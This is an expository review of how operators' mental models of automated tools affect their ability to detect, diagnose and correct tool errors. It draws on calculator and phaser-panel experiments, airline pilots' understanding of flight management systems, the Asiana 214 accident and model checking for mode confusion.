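# How operators' mental models of automated tools affect their ability to detect, diagnose and correct tool errors

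## What a mental model of a tool is, shown on a small control panel

An operator is a person who uses or supervises a tool and can accept, override or correct what it does. Examples include pilots flying on autopilot, doctors using a diagnostic program and programmers reviewing code that an AI system wrote. *Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision*, a study from aviation psychology, describes how automation has shifted people from operating to supervising. It cites Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote in 1983 that automation leaves people two general tasks, monitoring the system and taking over from it. People who mostly supervise tend to miss system errors more often and take over less well, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem.

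Monitoring and taking over both depend on expectations. A pilot who expects the autopilot to level off at 5,000 feet notices when the aircraft keeps climbing, while a pilot without that expectation sees nothing wrong. Such expectations come from what psychologists call a mental model, a person's working beliefs about what a tool does, how it works and when it fails. People use these beliefs to predict what the tool will do and to explain what it did when a prediction fails.

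A functional model is knowledge of what a tool does and how to use it. Someone who knows that a microwave oven heats soup in two minutes, and that metal must stay out of it, has a functional model of the oven. A structural model is knowledge of the parts or processes inside the tool that produce its behaviour. Someone who knows that the oven works by agitating water molecules has a structural model, and could work out why a dry plate stays cooler than the food on it. Most people have structural models of very few of the tools they own.

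Handling a tool's error can involve detection, diagnosis and correction, and a mental model may help with one of these but not another. Suppose a navigation app directs a driver towards a closed bridge. The driver detects the error by noticing that the route is wrong, and diagnoses it by working out that the app's map predates the closure. Taking another road is correction, and so is updating the map so that the error does not recur. The driver can take another road without knowing why the app went wrong, so correction does not always need diagnosis, but a driver who skips the diagnosis may well be directed to the same bridge again.

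In *Understanding human management of automation errors*, McBride, Rogers and Fisk (2013) reviewed research on how people detect, understand and correct automation errors, a process they call error management. They sort the variables that affect it into four groups. Automation variables are properties of the tool, such as how often it fails. Person variables are properties of the operator, such as training. Task variables are properties of the job, such as how long a check takes, since operators skip long checks more often than short ones. Emergent variables, such as trust, arise only when a particular person works with a particular tool. A mental model is hard to place in a single group because it depends on both training and the tool's displays, and it changes with use. McBride and colleagues considered error management poorly understood, and they drew attention to the variables that designers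 and trainers can change. What an operator knows about the tool is one of the easier things to change, at least in principle, because an instructor can teach it.

### Where models come from, and why they stay incomplete

Operators, however, alter what they are taught as they learn it. *Some Observations on Mental Models* (Norman, 1983) distinguishes a device from two descriptions of it. Teachers, designers and engineers devise a conceptual model, which they intend to be accurate, consistent and complete. The mental model is what the user actually believes, and it is usually none of those things. (Norman also includes the scientist's conception of the user's mental model, which can be wrong too.) Users form their beliefs from instruction, observation and inference, and revise them until the beliefs work well enough. This revision depends on feedback. A user with a false belief about the device's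 internal state may discover the mistake if the device shows that state, but can otherwise hold the belief for years.

People also use what they know about familiar devices to understand a new one, and this can mislead them. In a study reported in *The Role of Prior Knowledge in Operating Equipment From Written Instructions* (Kieras, 1985), the psychologist David Kieras asked electronics experts, many of them former military technicians, to describe devices he put in front of them. One device, a kind of signal generator, had its output connectors on the left of the front panel, where manufacturers customarily put inputs. One expert had learned from years of experience to expect inputs there, so the layout confused him about the device as a whole.

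The same interviews suggest that people have little structural knowledge of devices. Experts and students both talked readily about what a device was for and how to work it, but even the experts tended not to mention how it worked inside. When Kieras prompted students directly for that information, they gave more of it, but it was sketchy and inconsistent, more so for a television set than for simpler devices. He suspected that the face-to-face set-up of the first study had suppressed some of what people knew, so the experts' silence is only weak evidence that they lacked this knowledge. The students' sketchy answers are stronger evidence because Kieras had asked them directly.

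Norman watched people think aloud as they did arithmetic on pocket calculators. He concluded that mental models are incomplete, and that people forget parts of them and confuse the rules for one device with those for a similar one. People's ability to "run" a model in their heads, stepping through what the device would do next, is severely limited. They keep up habits they themselves call superstitious, and they gladly perform extra physical actions to save some thinking.

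The CLEAR key illustrates nearly all of this. Some of the calculators needed clearing before a new problem and others did not. Norman's subjects cleared every one of them, generally several times, and said things like "you never know, sometimes it doesn't register." The same uncertainty made one subject reluctant to press CLEAR in the middle of a problem, for fear of erasing too much. Another refused to use the calculator's memory at all and wrote her partial results on paper. Norman thought the over-clearing sensible. One crude rule works on every calculator, takes an extra keystroke or two, and spares the user from remembering which ones need clearing. The subjects knew that their models were incomplete and used the extra keystrokes to guard against mistakes. These are one observer's notes rather than a controlled test, but an experiment from the same year also found, and measured, this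 trade of extra actions for less thought.

### A phaser bank with four lights

In *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, a technical report for the US Office of Naval Research, Kieras and Bovair (1983) began with two intuitions that they considered equally strong. One was that knowing how a device works inside must be of great value to its operator. The other was that this knowledge is probably useless. The telephone supports the second intuition, since almost everybody could dial an overseas call but hardly anybody knew how the exchange connected it.

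To test this, they built a panel of switches, buttons and lights, connected to a laboratory computer that simulated a machine. They told some of their subjects a story in which the panel fired the phasers, the energy weapons of the starship *Enterprise* from *Star Trek*. The machine is simple. Power comes in from the ship when the operator turns on the power switch. It flows to an energy booster, which raises it to the level the weapon needs, and then to a main accumulator and a secondary accumulator, which both store it. A rotary selector with a neutral position connects one accumulator or the other to the phaser bank. Each accumulator has its own firing button. When the operator sets the selector to an accumulator and presses that accumulator's button, the stored energy discharges into the phaser bank and the phasers fire.

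The panel has four indicator lights, one each for ship's power, the booster, the main accumulator, and the phaser bank. The phaser bank's light flashes when the phasers fire. A light comes on only if its component is working and receiving energy. The secondary accumulator has no light.

That omission makes the panel a good exercise in diagnosis. With the power on, an operator who knows the layout can reason as follows.

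| What the operator sees | What follows | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Booster light dark | The booster has failed, so neither accumulator is getting energy | Report the fault at once; firing is impossible |
| Booster light on, main accumulator light dark | The main accumulator has failed | Go to the secondary; if that does not fire, report the fault |
| Both lights on, main button pressed, no flash | The main accumulator is working, so the phaser bank must have failed | Report the fault; the secondary cannot help |
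| Both lights on, secondary button pressed, no flash | Either the secondary accumulator or the phaser bank has failed | Try the main accumulator to find out |

In the first two rows, the operator can identify the fault from the lights before pressing anything. In the last row, the failed secondary accumulator changes no light, so the operator has to test for it by trying to fire the phasers through the main accumulator. If they fire, the secondary accumulator was at fault. An operator who knows the panel's structure can work out that the lights won't show this fault and which test would identify it.

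Detecting a fault on this panel, by contrast, takes almost no effort. The phaser light should flash, and when it does not, anyone can see that something is wrong, whether or not they know the story about boosters. The structural model helps with diagnosis and correction. Errors are harder to detect in most of the tools that people supervise today, because a wrong diagnosis or a faulty line of code often looks exactly like a right one. We can therefore learn little from the panel results about how people detect errors of that kind.

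### Learning with the diagram and learning by rote

Kieras and Bovair recruited participants on campus, paid them $5 a session, and obtained usable data from 40. Twenty first studied the phaser story and a diagram of the power flow, and had to answer all 12 quiz questions correctly before going on. The other 20 learned by rote and were told only that the aim was to make a certain light flash, with no mention of phasers or accumulators.

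Everyone then learned the same 10 procedures in the same words, because the instructions named the controls by abbreviations that suited either group. Two procedures were for normal operation, one for each accumulator. The other eight were for malfunctions and ended either in a successful firing by the alternative route or in typing "E" to report that firing was impossible. Learners first followed the computer's prompts for each step, then entered the whole sequence from memory, and moved on after three perfect runs in a row.

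The tests had 16 trials, half normal and half with a fault, and gave no feedback. Subjects took the first test straight after training and were told to do exactly what they had learned. They took the second immediately afterwards and were invited to find shortcuts. About a week later, 18 of the model group and 19 of the rote group returned for the third.

| Measure | Taught the model | Taught by rote |
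|---|---|---|
| Mean time to learn a procedure | 194 s | 270 s |
| Mean errors per procedure during teaching | 0.44 | 0.93 |
| Correct on the first test | 82% | 70% |
| Correct on the second test, shortcuts invited | 81% | 60% |
| Correct after a week | 78% | 71% |
| Shortcut taken after a week, where one existed | 48% | 16% |
| Time to carry out a taught procedure after a week | 16.2 s | 19.2 s |

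The model group did better on every line. However, subjects spent an average of 1,141 seconds learning the model, and it saved them about 760 seconds over the ten procedures, so a trainer who cared only about finishing the first session quickly would have left the diagram out. The benefit has to come from what happened later. The statistics for the tests also deserve a little caution, because Kieras and Bovair ran chi-square tests that treated some 1,900 responses from 40 people as independent.

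In training, the groups differed significantly on only three procedures: the first one subjects learned, and the two in which they first met a failed accumulator and had to switch to its partner. Rote learners took 390 and 380 seconds on those two, compared with 183 and 137 for the model group. Switching accumulators is the obvious thing to do for someone who has the diagram, but without it the procedure is an arbitrary string of eight steps that starts like another procedure and then differs.

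The shortcuts are perhaps the clearest sign that people were reasoning from structure. Kieras and Bovair had deliberately put useless steps in four of the malfunction procedures. When the booster failed, for instance, subjects were taught to set the selector and press the firing button, even though the dark booster light already showed that the attempt was pointless. A week later, when subjects were told to use the main accumulator and the booster was out, model subjects skipped the useless steps on 72% of trials and rote subjects on 32%. Inviting the rote group to look for shortcuts lowered its accuracy from 70% to 60%, since those subjects had no way of telling which steps mattered.

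The results so far favor structural knowledge, but the model group still made many errors when the machine malfunctioned. Both groups handled the normal trials almost perfectly after a week. In the eight malfunction situations, the published scores average about 59% correct for the model group, whose members had passed a quiz on how the machine worked, and 51% for the rote group. Some of the errors reflect strict scoring, since any unnecessary step made a response incorrect.

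The worst case was a failed phaser bank with the main accumulator selected. The main accumulator's light is on, the operator presses the button, and nothing flashes. By the reasoning in the table above, the phaser bank has failed and trying the secondary accumulator is pointless. Yet about 80% of model subjects and 90% of rote subjects tried it. After a week, the model group got this situation right on 11% of trials and the rote group on 21%, though the difference was not significant. Kieras and Bovair concluded that people had reduced the malfunction procedures to a single rule: try the accumulator you were told to use, then try the other, then give up. Like pressing the CLEAR key in Norman's example, following the rule takes a few extra movements but saves having to think about what a lit lamp implies. It may also matter that the meaning of the booster and main accumulator lights was among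 the things people most often got wrong in the quiz, because a structural model is not much use for diagnosis if the operator is unsure how the lights relate to the parts.

Subjects also made the opposite kind of error, never pressing the firing button because they had wrongly concluded that the device could not work. This accounted for 28% of the model group's 174 errors and 5% of the rote group's 300, or roughly 49 cases against 15. People who had learned to infer the state of the machine sometimes trusted the inference and skipped the test. In a recent experiment with AI tools, structural knowledge also went together with worse checking. Kieras and Bovair took the different pattern of errors as evidence that the model group had not simply tried harder, and they stated that a device model can impair some aspects of performance. A false alarm hardly matters on this panel, where its only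 consequence is a keystroke, but it could be the most serious error on other equipment.

### Working the procedures out from nothing

The first experiment did not show why the story helped. It may only have made the material more meaningful, and so easier to remember. Kieras and Bovair thought that subjects with the diagram could also work out what the next step had to be, even when they had half forgotten a procedure. If so, people with the diagram should be able to find the procedures without being taught them.

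The second experiment tested this on ten new students, five with the model and five without. Nobody taught them any procedures, and they had to make the phasers fire, or the light flash, while thinking aloud. The experimenters counted each time a student changed a control.

All five model subjects tried the main accumulator first and took an average of 7.4 actions, when the minimum was seven. The only one who took extra actions tried to fire before switching on the power, to see whether the accumulators still held a charge from earlier. Four of the five rote subjects found the secondary accumulator first, and took an average of 26 actions for a procedure that needs five.

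Then the experimenters introduced faults. On the first run through the eight malfunctions, rote subjects averaged 23.1 actions per malfunction and model subjects 9.2. The gap was widest for a failed booster, which all subjects encountered first, at 46.6 actions against 9.8. Many of the rote group's actions were ones the diagram rules out, such as pressing the main button with the selector on the secondary, or pressing buttons with the power off. Only 43% of their button presses on that run made sense given the machine's layout, compared with 85% of the model group's.

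In the transcripts, rote subjects, who had no explanation of the machine, searched from left to right or tried every combination in turn. When that failed, they formed theories about the sequence of trials ("Second in a row won't work") or about the experimenters ("You might be tricking me"). One wanted to throw the machine out of the window. The panel behaved the same way for the other group, who found it consistent and made jokes about Spock. A fault that one person's model explains can look like noise to someone whose model doesn't explain it, and that person then has little reason to keep looking for a cause.

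But with practice and feedback, the rote group came to perform much like the model group. By their third run, the rote subjects averaged 8.2 actions, about the same as the model group's 8.4 on its second, and the two groups were pressing buttons in much the same pattern. Even in the first experiment, most of the rote subjects had worked out that the leftmost switch turned the power on. The diagram spared people most of the trial and error, which matters a great deal when a fault is new or a wrong move does damage, but not very much otherwise. With five people in each group, the exact figures could easily change if the experiment were repeated, but a difference as large as the one on the first run is unlikely to be due to chance.

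The model subjects' explanations were not always right either. When the main accumulator's light stayed dark, they commonly said that it was getting no power from the booster, as though a wire had broken. They had been taught that this meant the accumulator itself had failed. Some subjects in both groups suggested that an indicator light might be faulty. Kieras and Bovair scored that as incorrect, as it was for their simulated panel, but remarked that broken wires, burnt-out indicators and bad switches may be the most common faults in real electrical equipment. A repair engineer would need to know whether the accumulator had failed or was only cut off, but the operator should switch to the other one in either case, so the broken-wire theory did no harm here.

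### Relevance over depth

Kieras and Bovair therefore argued that a structural model helps only when it lets the user infer what to do. The model can be shallow and incomplete as long as it covers the parts of the mechanism between the user's controls and the user's goal. For example, the subjects did not need to know how an accumulator stores energy, and nobody taught them this.

A follow-up tested this directly. The pair's 1984 journal article mentions it briefly, and Kieras (1984), in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, gives the full account. The original lesson had mixed the *Star Trek* story and its background science with the plain facts about which control sits on which power path. Kieras separated the two. Thirty students learned one, both or neither, and then tried to work out the procedures. In a sense, the group that got only the story received the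 deepest material. They read about matter and antimatter, dilithium crystals, and the collapse of "energon rings" under a supply of vector bosons, with a diagram of the storage vessel, and had to pass a quiz on it. Their text was about as long as the others but mentioned none of the controls or indicators.

Students who knew the power paths needed an average of 6.3 actions for each situation, whether the components were called phasers and accumulators or had bland invented names like "pulser" and "activator". Students who did not know the paths needed 21.0. Among these, those who had the physics lesson averaged 17.7 actions and those who had no lesson averaged 24.3. Kieras found no significant effect of the story, but with only five people in each of these two groups, he could have missed a modest benefit. The physics group's lesson was also long and colourful, yet they needed far more actions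 than the students who knew the paths. This rules out the explanation that the model group did better in the first experiment merely because it had spent longer with the material or enjoyed it more.

Kieras later wrote a computer program that stored the diagram as a set of connections, along with a few general rules about power flowing along paths. Those rules were enough to derive the operating procedures. The program also predicted how long people would pause before each action, based on how much inference the step required, and the students' recorded times supported these predictions. This is about as explicit as anyone in the period got about what "having a mental model" might consist of, which here is only a list of what connects to what and the ability to follow a path through it.

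By the same argument, structural knowledge should be worthless when a device is very simple or the operator has already practised a procedure for every situation that will come up, because there is nothing left to infer. That is why telephone users can ignore the exchange. Kieras and Bovair expected the knowledge to help when the equipment is new, when the operator has forgotten a procedure, when someone wants a result that no procedure covers, and when something has broken but the work must go on. Catching and repairing a tool's errors falls mostly under the last case. However, their subjects had a completely accurate model of a machine with five parts that never changed, and few operators of real tools can count on having either such an accurate model or such a simple, stable machine.

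Even here, a couple of the think-aloud subjects seemed to believe that the selector sat between the booster and the accumulators, so that turning it to "main" switched on the main accumulator. This mistake shows up only when there is a fault, because in normal use the same sequence of controls fires the phasers under either belief. In the true layout, a dark main accumulator light indicates a fault as soon as the power is on. Someone with the false model would expect the light to stay dark until the selector was turned to "main", and so would take the symptom for normal.

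## Airline pilots and the flight management system

Unlike the phaser panel, an airliner's automation sometimes changes state when nobody has touched a control. It changes state many times during a flight, so a pilot has to know both how it behaves in each state and which state it is in now.

A flight management system is a group of computers that helps pilots plan a route, navigate and manage the aircraft's performance. It can also fly the aircraft, using an autopilot to steer and an autothrottle to set engine thrust. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, studied how pilots understood the version on the Boeing 737-300. Pilots can type in a whole flight path, including the altitude and speed to reach at each point, for the computer to follow. For a quick change, they use a separate panel, where they turn a knob to set a single target, such as a new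 altitude, and press a button to choose a mode for reaching it.

A mode is a state of a tool that determines how it responds to a given input or situation. In vertical navigation mode, the aircraft follows a climb or descent that the computer has calculated from the typed entries. In vertical speed mode, it climbs or descends at a rate the pilot has dialled in. The system offers at least five ways of changing altitude. Short labels on the attitude display, which shows pitch and bank, indicate which modes are active.

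Pilots make many mode changes by pressing a button, but the system makes others on its own. When the aircraft reaches its selected altitude, the system switches to holding that altitude, and the pilot has to engage a climb mode again to go higher. The system also changes mode to protect the aircraft. If a pilot in vertical speed mode selects a climb so steep that the airspeed leaves its permitted range, the system reverts to level change mode to keep the speed safe. The rate of climb can then change dramatically without any action by the crew.

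Sarter and Woods use the term mode awareness for a supervisor's ability to track what the automation is doing and anticipate what it will do next. Their most serious example is a 1990 crash at Bangalore. Selecting a lower altitude while that aircraft's automation was already levelling off engaged a mode called open descent, which idles the engines. The pilot did this, apparently without realising that the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target altitude. Ten seconds before impact, the crew discovered what had happened, too late for the engines to regain power.

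An automation surprise is an event in which a tool does something its operator did not expect. Many surprises occur when the tool is working as its designers intended. Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire about such events to 887 pilots at one airline and got 135 replies. About two-thirds of those who replied agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. With so few replies, these shares may not hold for the airline as a whole, but the descriptions that came with them are useful.

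One crew, for example, had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet. Air traffic control told them to level off at 29,000, but they did not change the cruise altitude in the computer. The aircraft later reached the point where the display showed the descent starting, but it stayed level. By the time the pilots worked out why, the aircraft's speed had fallen from 280 to 190 knots. When they started the descent themselves, the computer commanded a descent rate of 6,000 feet a minute to get back down to its planned path.

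### Twenty pilots in a simulator

Pilots can report only the surprises they noticed, so Sarter and Woods also tested 20 airline pilots in a simulator. Each pilot flew a trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco that took about 60 minutes. Fourteen had flown the 737-300 for an airline, and six were finishing their training for it. An instructor played both the other pilot and the air traffic controller, while an observer sat behind and recorded what the pilot did. The researchers planted tasks and failures in the flight that matched the complaints from the questionnaire. In quiet moments, they also asked what the pilot knew and what he would do in situations they had no time to simulate.

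Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route, building a holding pattern, setting up an instrument approach and entering altitude restrictions. More than 14 showed deficiencies on each of seven other tasks. Several of these involve the approach mode, in which the aircraft follows two radio beams to the runway. The localizer beam marks the centreline, and the glideslope beam marks the angle of descent.

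| Task | How the pilots did |
|---|---|
| Abort a take-off at 40 knots with the autothrottle on | 4 of 20 disconnected the autothrottle at once |
| Predict the mode labels during the take-off roll | 5 expected both of the main labels, 12 expected one, 3 could not predict any |
| Say when the go-around mode, for abandoning a landing, becomes available | 5 knew the altitude |
| Disengage the approach mode once the aircraft is following both beams | 3 knew all three ways, 7 knew none |
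| Explain how the system controls speed in two types of vertical navigation descent | 9 knew it for one type, 8 for the other |
| Say where each of those descents ends | 12 knew it for one type, 9 for the other |
| Say what follows if the glideslope signal fails above or below 1,500 feet | 54% knew for above, 15% for below |

The percentages in the last row cannot come from 20 pilots. They fit 13, so some pilots probably did not get the question.

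The aborted take-off shows how a pilot can know a procedure well and still misjudge a situation. At the start of a take-off, the pilot moves the throttle levers forward and presses a button, and the autothrottle then drives the levers to take-off thrust. It continues to do so until the aircraft reaches 64 knots, after which the levers stay where the pilot puts them. If the pilot pulls them back to abort at 40 knots, the autothrottle will advance them again unless the pilot disconnects it, and the engines will return to take-off thrust while the pilot is trying to stop.

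Just before take-off, the researchers asked each pilot how to abort at 40 knots. Sixteen gave the usual procedure of throttles back, reverse thrust and manual brakes. When the researchers asked these pilots whether they would also disconnect the autothrottle, three realised what they had missed, and two were unsure and said they would hold the levers back by hand. Of the four who disconnected it straight away, one thought this was standard procedure and did not know what would happen if he left it connected, though he would have stopped the aircraft just as effectively as the three who understood the reason.

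Sarter and Woods concluded that 13 of the 20 pilots did not understand how the autothrottle controls thrust during take-off. Another three could describe its modes correctly in the debriefing but had not applied this knowledge to the question. Sarter and Woods call this inert knowledge, which a person can recite but fails to use when it is needed. The pilots were only describing what they would do, and in a real aircraft some might have felt the levers moving and held them. Sarter and Woods doubted this, because a pilot who doesn't know that the autothrottle is still active has no reason to expect the levers to move.

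Disengaging the approach mode may matter even more, because a controller can order a sudden turn away from other traffic late in the approach. Seven pilots knew no way to do it, and another seven suggested a mix of methods that work and methods that do not. Six pilots thought pressing the approach button a second time would be enough. *Crew Awareness of & Authority Over Systems Affecting Flight Path & Energy* (2025), from the pilots' federation IFALPA, calls for crews to be able to instantly disengage or override any system that affects the flight path. Most of the pilots in the study could not have counted on disengaging the approach mode instantly, although the aircraft allowed it.

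The researchers also tested detection directly by cutting the glideslope signal at about 3,000 feet on the final descent. When the signal is lost at that height, the glideslope indicator and the guidance bars disappear from the attitude display, and the aircraft keeps descending at its current rate. A warning flag appears only on a standby instrument. Some pilots took a long time to realise that anything was wrong, in a few cases several minutes, although they were looking straight at the display. At a typical descent rate of 700 feet a minute, an aircraft would reach the ground from that height in a little over four minutes.

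Sarter and Woods did not time the pilots or count how many were slow, so the result is only an observation, but it suggests a weakness in the display. The pilots had to notice that something had disappeared from the screen, whereas a dark lamp on the phaser panel was easy to read because the lamp was still there. Even a pilot who knew exactly what a glideslope failure does could therefore have missed this one.

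Experience helped with some tasks. All six trainees and five of the 14 experienced pilots failed to explain what happens if a pilot asks for too steep a climb in vertical speed mode. Five trainees could not program an intermediate descent to avoid traffic, while every experienced pilot could. All the trainees and half the experienced pilots had trouble using the navigation computer to follow a radio bearing away from a beacon, which requires creating a point for the aircraft to fly towards. Five trainees entered a new target at least once and forgot to engage a mode to reach it. Two experienced pilots made this mistake once each.

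Sarter and Woods reported no other major differences between the groups, so the experienced pilots had no clear advantage in the aborted take-off or the glideslope failure. With only six trainees, the study could easily have missed a moderate advantage. Still, line flying gives pilots plenty of practice at programming descents but almost none at aborting a take-off at 40 knots.

The pilots had also been unaware of some of these gaps. One said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Sarter and Woods thought the experienced pilots in particular had more problems than one would expect from the survey answers. They suggested that pilots stay with a few familiar methods that work, so they seldom meet situations that would expose a false belief. Norman's calculator users also kept to a few safe habits, but they knew their models were incomplete.

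### Five surprises to explain

In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe used a questionnaire to ask 202 airline pilots to explain events in which the automation had done something unexpected. The pilots were asked to give as many possible causes as they could. The researchers discarded 24 forms as too unclear or incomplete, which left 178, from 97 captains and 81 first officers. The questionnaire had two versions. All the pilots explained the take-off event, and half explained each of the other events.

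An explanation counted as acceptable if the pilot gave an accurate cause, even without saying how it produced the behaviour. Suggesting how to resolve the problem without saying why it had happened did not count. The last column gives the share of pilots whose explanations of an event were all acceptable.

| What happened | Why | All explanations acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| After a sharp turn, the aircraft flew through the localizer and came back to it from the other side | It met the beam too fast or at too great an angle to turn in time | 83.1% |
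| The pilot selected a lower altitude during a climb, but the aircraft kept climbing | The system was already capturing the earlier altitude and no longer responded to the new one | 49.4% |
| Just after take-off, the pilot commanded a turn away from a hill, but the aircraft flew straight on | The system does not release its limits on the take-off track until the aircraft reaches a certain height | 48.3% |
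| The pilot entered a new runway, but the aircraft did not join the new approach | The change left a gap in the flight plan, and the aircraft kept its last heading | 29.2% |
| The pilot programmed a descent correctly, but the aircraft missed its altitude restrictions | Whether it can meet them depends on its position, height, speed and energy, in a calculation the pilot cannot see | 21.3% |

The paper's abstract gives the range as 19% to 86%, but 19 and 86 are the lowest and highest numbers of pilots in the results table, not percentages.

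Mauro and colleagues attribute the order to the complexity of the automation in each event. A pilot flying by hand at the same speed and angle would also overshoot the localizer, so anyone who can fly can work out why the autopilot did. The altitude capture and the take-off limit have no equivalent in manual flying, so a pilot has to remember these rules. The last two events also depend on how the computer stores and uses data, which pilots mostly can't see from the cockpit. If the pilot changes the runway before a point that both approaches share, the gap never appears, so the same action works only some of the time.

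Flight hours, years of flying, rank and recent flying did not predict how well pilots explained the events. Neither did where they said they had learned about automation. Pilots with more experience of automated aircraft did slightly worse, but the difference was not statistically significant. Captains had spent an average of about 9,400 hours in automated aircraft and first officers about 2,100. Captains also rated the flight management system as more understandable than first officers did.

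Mauro and colleagues did not establish why experience made so little difference, and they say an unmeasured factor might explain the variation between pilots. Sarter and Woods's account of hidden gaps fits the result well. Descents that go to plan look the same to pilots who know how the computer calculates them and to pilots who do not, so pilots can fly many of them without discovering that their beliefs are wrong. When a descent goes wrong, the pilot can take over by hand and may never learn the reason. The source of training may not matter because much of the training is similar. According to Mauro and colleagues, one response to complex automation has been to teach pilots a limited set of procedures and restrict them to those, which leaves pilots unprepared when conditions differ.

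Pilots who considered the flight management system more predictable gave better explanations. This is probably because people who understand a system find it more predictable, though a single questionnaire cannot rule out other interpretations.

### Four things to know about a mode

Mauro and colleagues do not ask pilots to learn the engineering. For each mode, they want pilots to know:

1. what the system is controlling, such as pitch or thrust;
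2. which data about the aircraft it is using, such as the height from one particular altimeter;
3. which targets it is pursuing, and where those targets come from;
4. what it will do when it reaches a target or fails to reach it.

Like the phaser diagram, the list is meant to let the user infer what to do. A pilot who knew these four things about altitude capture would know that the aircraft was still heading for the old altitude and would not respond to the new one. However, Mauro and colleagues only proposed the list and did not train anyone with it, so their study cannot show whether pilots who learn it are surprised less often.

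Pilots can find it hard to learn which sensors an automated system uses. Dekker examined the human factors in the 2009 crash of Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a Boeing 737, near Amsterdam. The aircraft had two radio altimeters, and the left one was faulty. The autothrottle took its height from the left altimeter even while the right-hand flight computer was flying the aircraft, but the crew's training and manuals could have led them to believe that the fault had no consequences in that situation. Dekker found that 737 pilots had no way of learning otherwise from their training or documentation.

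Pilots can also lose what they have learned. In *Cognitive Skill Degradation*, Lubold, Finseth and colleagues (2024) compared three groups of eight pilots in simulators: those flying regularly, those who had last flown 6 to 12 months earlier, and those who had been away for 12 to 24 months. Knowledge of how the flight management and autoflight systems work and interact appeared more prone to decay than other knowledge. Time away did not explain all of the decay, and the groups were small. To improve training, Bender (2025) proposes dedicated, in-depth lessons on automation concepts and more consistency among the instructors who teach them.

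### Explaining a surprise and noticing one

Mauro and colleagues told pilots that the aircraft had done something unexpected, so their questionnaire measured only diagnosis. A pilot who could not explain the missed turn on paper might well notice it in flight with a hill ahead, and one who explained the altitude capture correctly might miss it during a busy climb. Diagnosis was easier than in flight because the pilots did not have to fly at the same time, but harder because they had only a few lines of text, without their usual displays, and some of the events might not have applied to the aircraft they were currently flying.

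The simulator study came closer to real work, but much of its evidence came from asking pilots questions, which can remind them of things they had not recalled on their own. Three pilots remembered the autothrottle only when someone mentioned it. Researchers can also compare a pilot's model with the machine's logic on paper, which shows where the two disagree but not whether the pilot will notice the disagreement.

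*Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness* (Johnson and Pritchett, 1995) tested whether 12 airline pilots would detect an error introduced without warning. The pilots flew simulated landing approaches in flight path angle mode, in which they set the angle of descent. During one approach, an experimenter triggered vertical speed mode instead, and the aircraft began to descend much too fast. Ten of the 12 pilots did not detect this before the aircraft had strayed significantly below its path.

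The two modes are easy to confuse on some aircraft. Sarter and Woods describe a cockpit in which pilots enter both values in the same window, so an angle of 2.5 degrees looks almost the same as a descent of 2,500 feet a minute. Johnson and Pritchett's pilots, however, had not chosen the wrong mode and had no particular reason to suspect that the mode was wrong. They could have described both modes correctly in a questionnaire and still missed the change.

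Recording where pilots look does not reliably show what they know. Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness*, point out that a pilot can look at an indication without taking it in, and can know something without having looked directly at it. Mauro, in *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise*, treats a mental model as a framework that the pilot has to keep filling with current information. The pilot has to know where to find that information, attend to it and interpret it correctly, and can fail at any of these steps despite knowing how the system works.

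### Asiana flight 214

A false belief about the automation can also stop a pilot from looking for errors. On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 operated by Asiana Airlines struck a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco, and three passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the sequence of events in its report, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014).

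The aircraft was too high on its approach. The pilot flying, a trainee captain on the 777, selected a mode called flight level change to bring it down faster. The altitude selected on the panel was above the aircraft, so the system started a climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle, which put the autothrottle into a hold mode that does not control airspeed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the mode change.

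Hold mode lets a pilot adjust the thrust temporarily without having to disengage the autothrottle, as was necessary on older aircraft, the NTSB investigator Roger Cox explains. The autothrottle senses the pilot's adjustment and stops controlling the levers. It can often engage again automatically, a feature often described as "waking up", but not when it is in hold mode during a flight level change. In terms of Mauro and colleagues' list, the autothrottle was controlling nothing and had no target speed, and it would do nothing when the speed fell too low.

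The NTSB found that the pilot had misunderstood how the autopilot and autothrottle interact in this mode, and how the automatic engagement works. It concluded that his "faulty mental model" had led him to switch off automatic speed control without meaning to. FlightGlobal reported that a government test pilot flying the Boeing 787, which has a similar autothrottle, told investigators that he did not understand the feature either. The head of training at a large 777 operator doubted that the feature was widely known.

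The crew could have detected the problem without knowing about hold mode, because the airspeed indicator showed the speed falling. At 500 feet the speed was correct but still dropping, and the engines were at idle. At about 200 feet the crew realized they were low and slow, but they did not try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft no longer could. The NTSB cited expectancy, reliance on automation, workload and fatigue as causes of the poor monitoring. A pilot who believes that the autothrottle is holding the speed has less reason to check it, but one accident with several causes cannot show how much that belief contributed.

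The crew could also have corrected the problem without diagnosing it, by adding thrust early enough. (The Boeing 737 MAX accidents also raised the question of whether pilots can correct a fault without knowing its cause.) The Asiana crew nearly restored speed control by accident. Each pilot had a switch for his flight director, the guidance bars on the attitude display. With the autopilot off, having both switches off at the same time would have made the autothrottle resume control and hold the approach speed of 137 knots. According to the slides in the NTSB's *Operational Factors*, Asiana's pilots had an informal practice of turning both off and then one back on, which the 777 manuals did not mention. On this approach the crew followed the practice only loosely, and the two switches were never off at the same time.

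## Calculating where a pilot's model and an autopilot disagree

Researchers learned of the surprises described so far after the automation was built, from pilots' reports, simulator sessions and accident investigations. Designers would rather find them earlier, and Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, describes a way to search for them by computer. The analyst writes down how the automation behaves and what a pilot might plausibly believe about it, and a program looks for a sequence of events after which the two no longer match.

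Both descriptions take the form of a state machine, which is a list of the states a system can be in, with rules for which state follows each input. For example, a desk lamp with one button has two states, on and off, and pressing the button switches it from one to the other. A model checker is a program that explores everything a state machine can do and tests at each step whether a stated condition holds. Because the number of states is finite, the program can stop once it has tried every input in every state it can reach, even though there are endless possible sequences of inputs. If the condition fails, the program prints the sequence of inputs that led to the failure.

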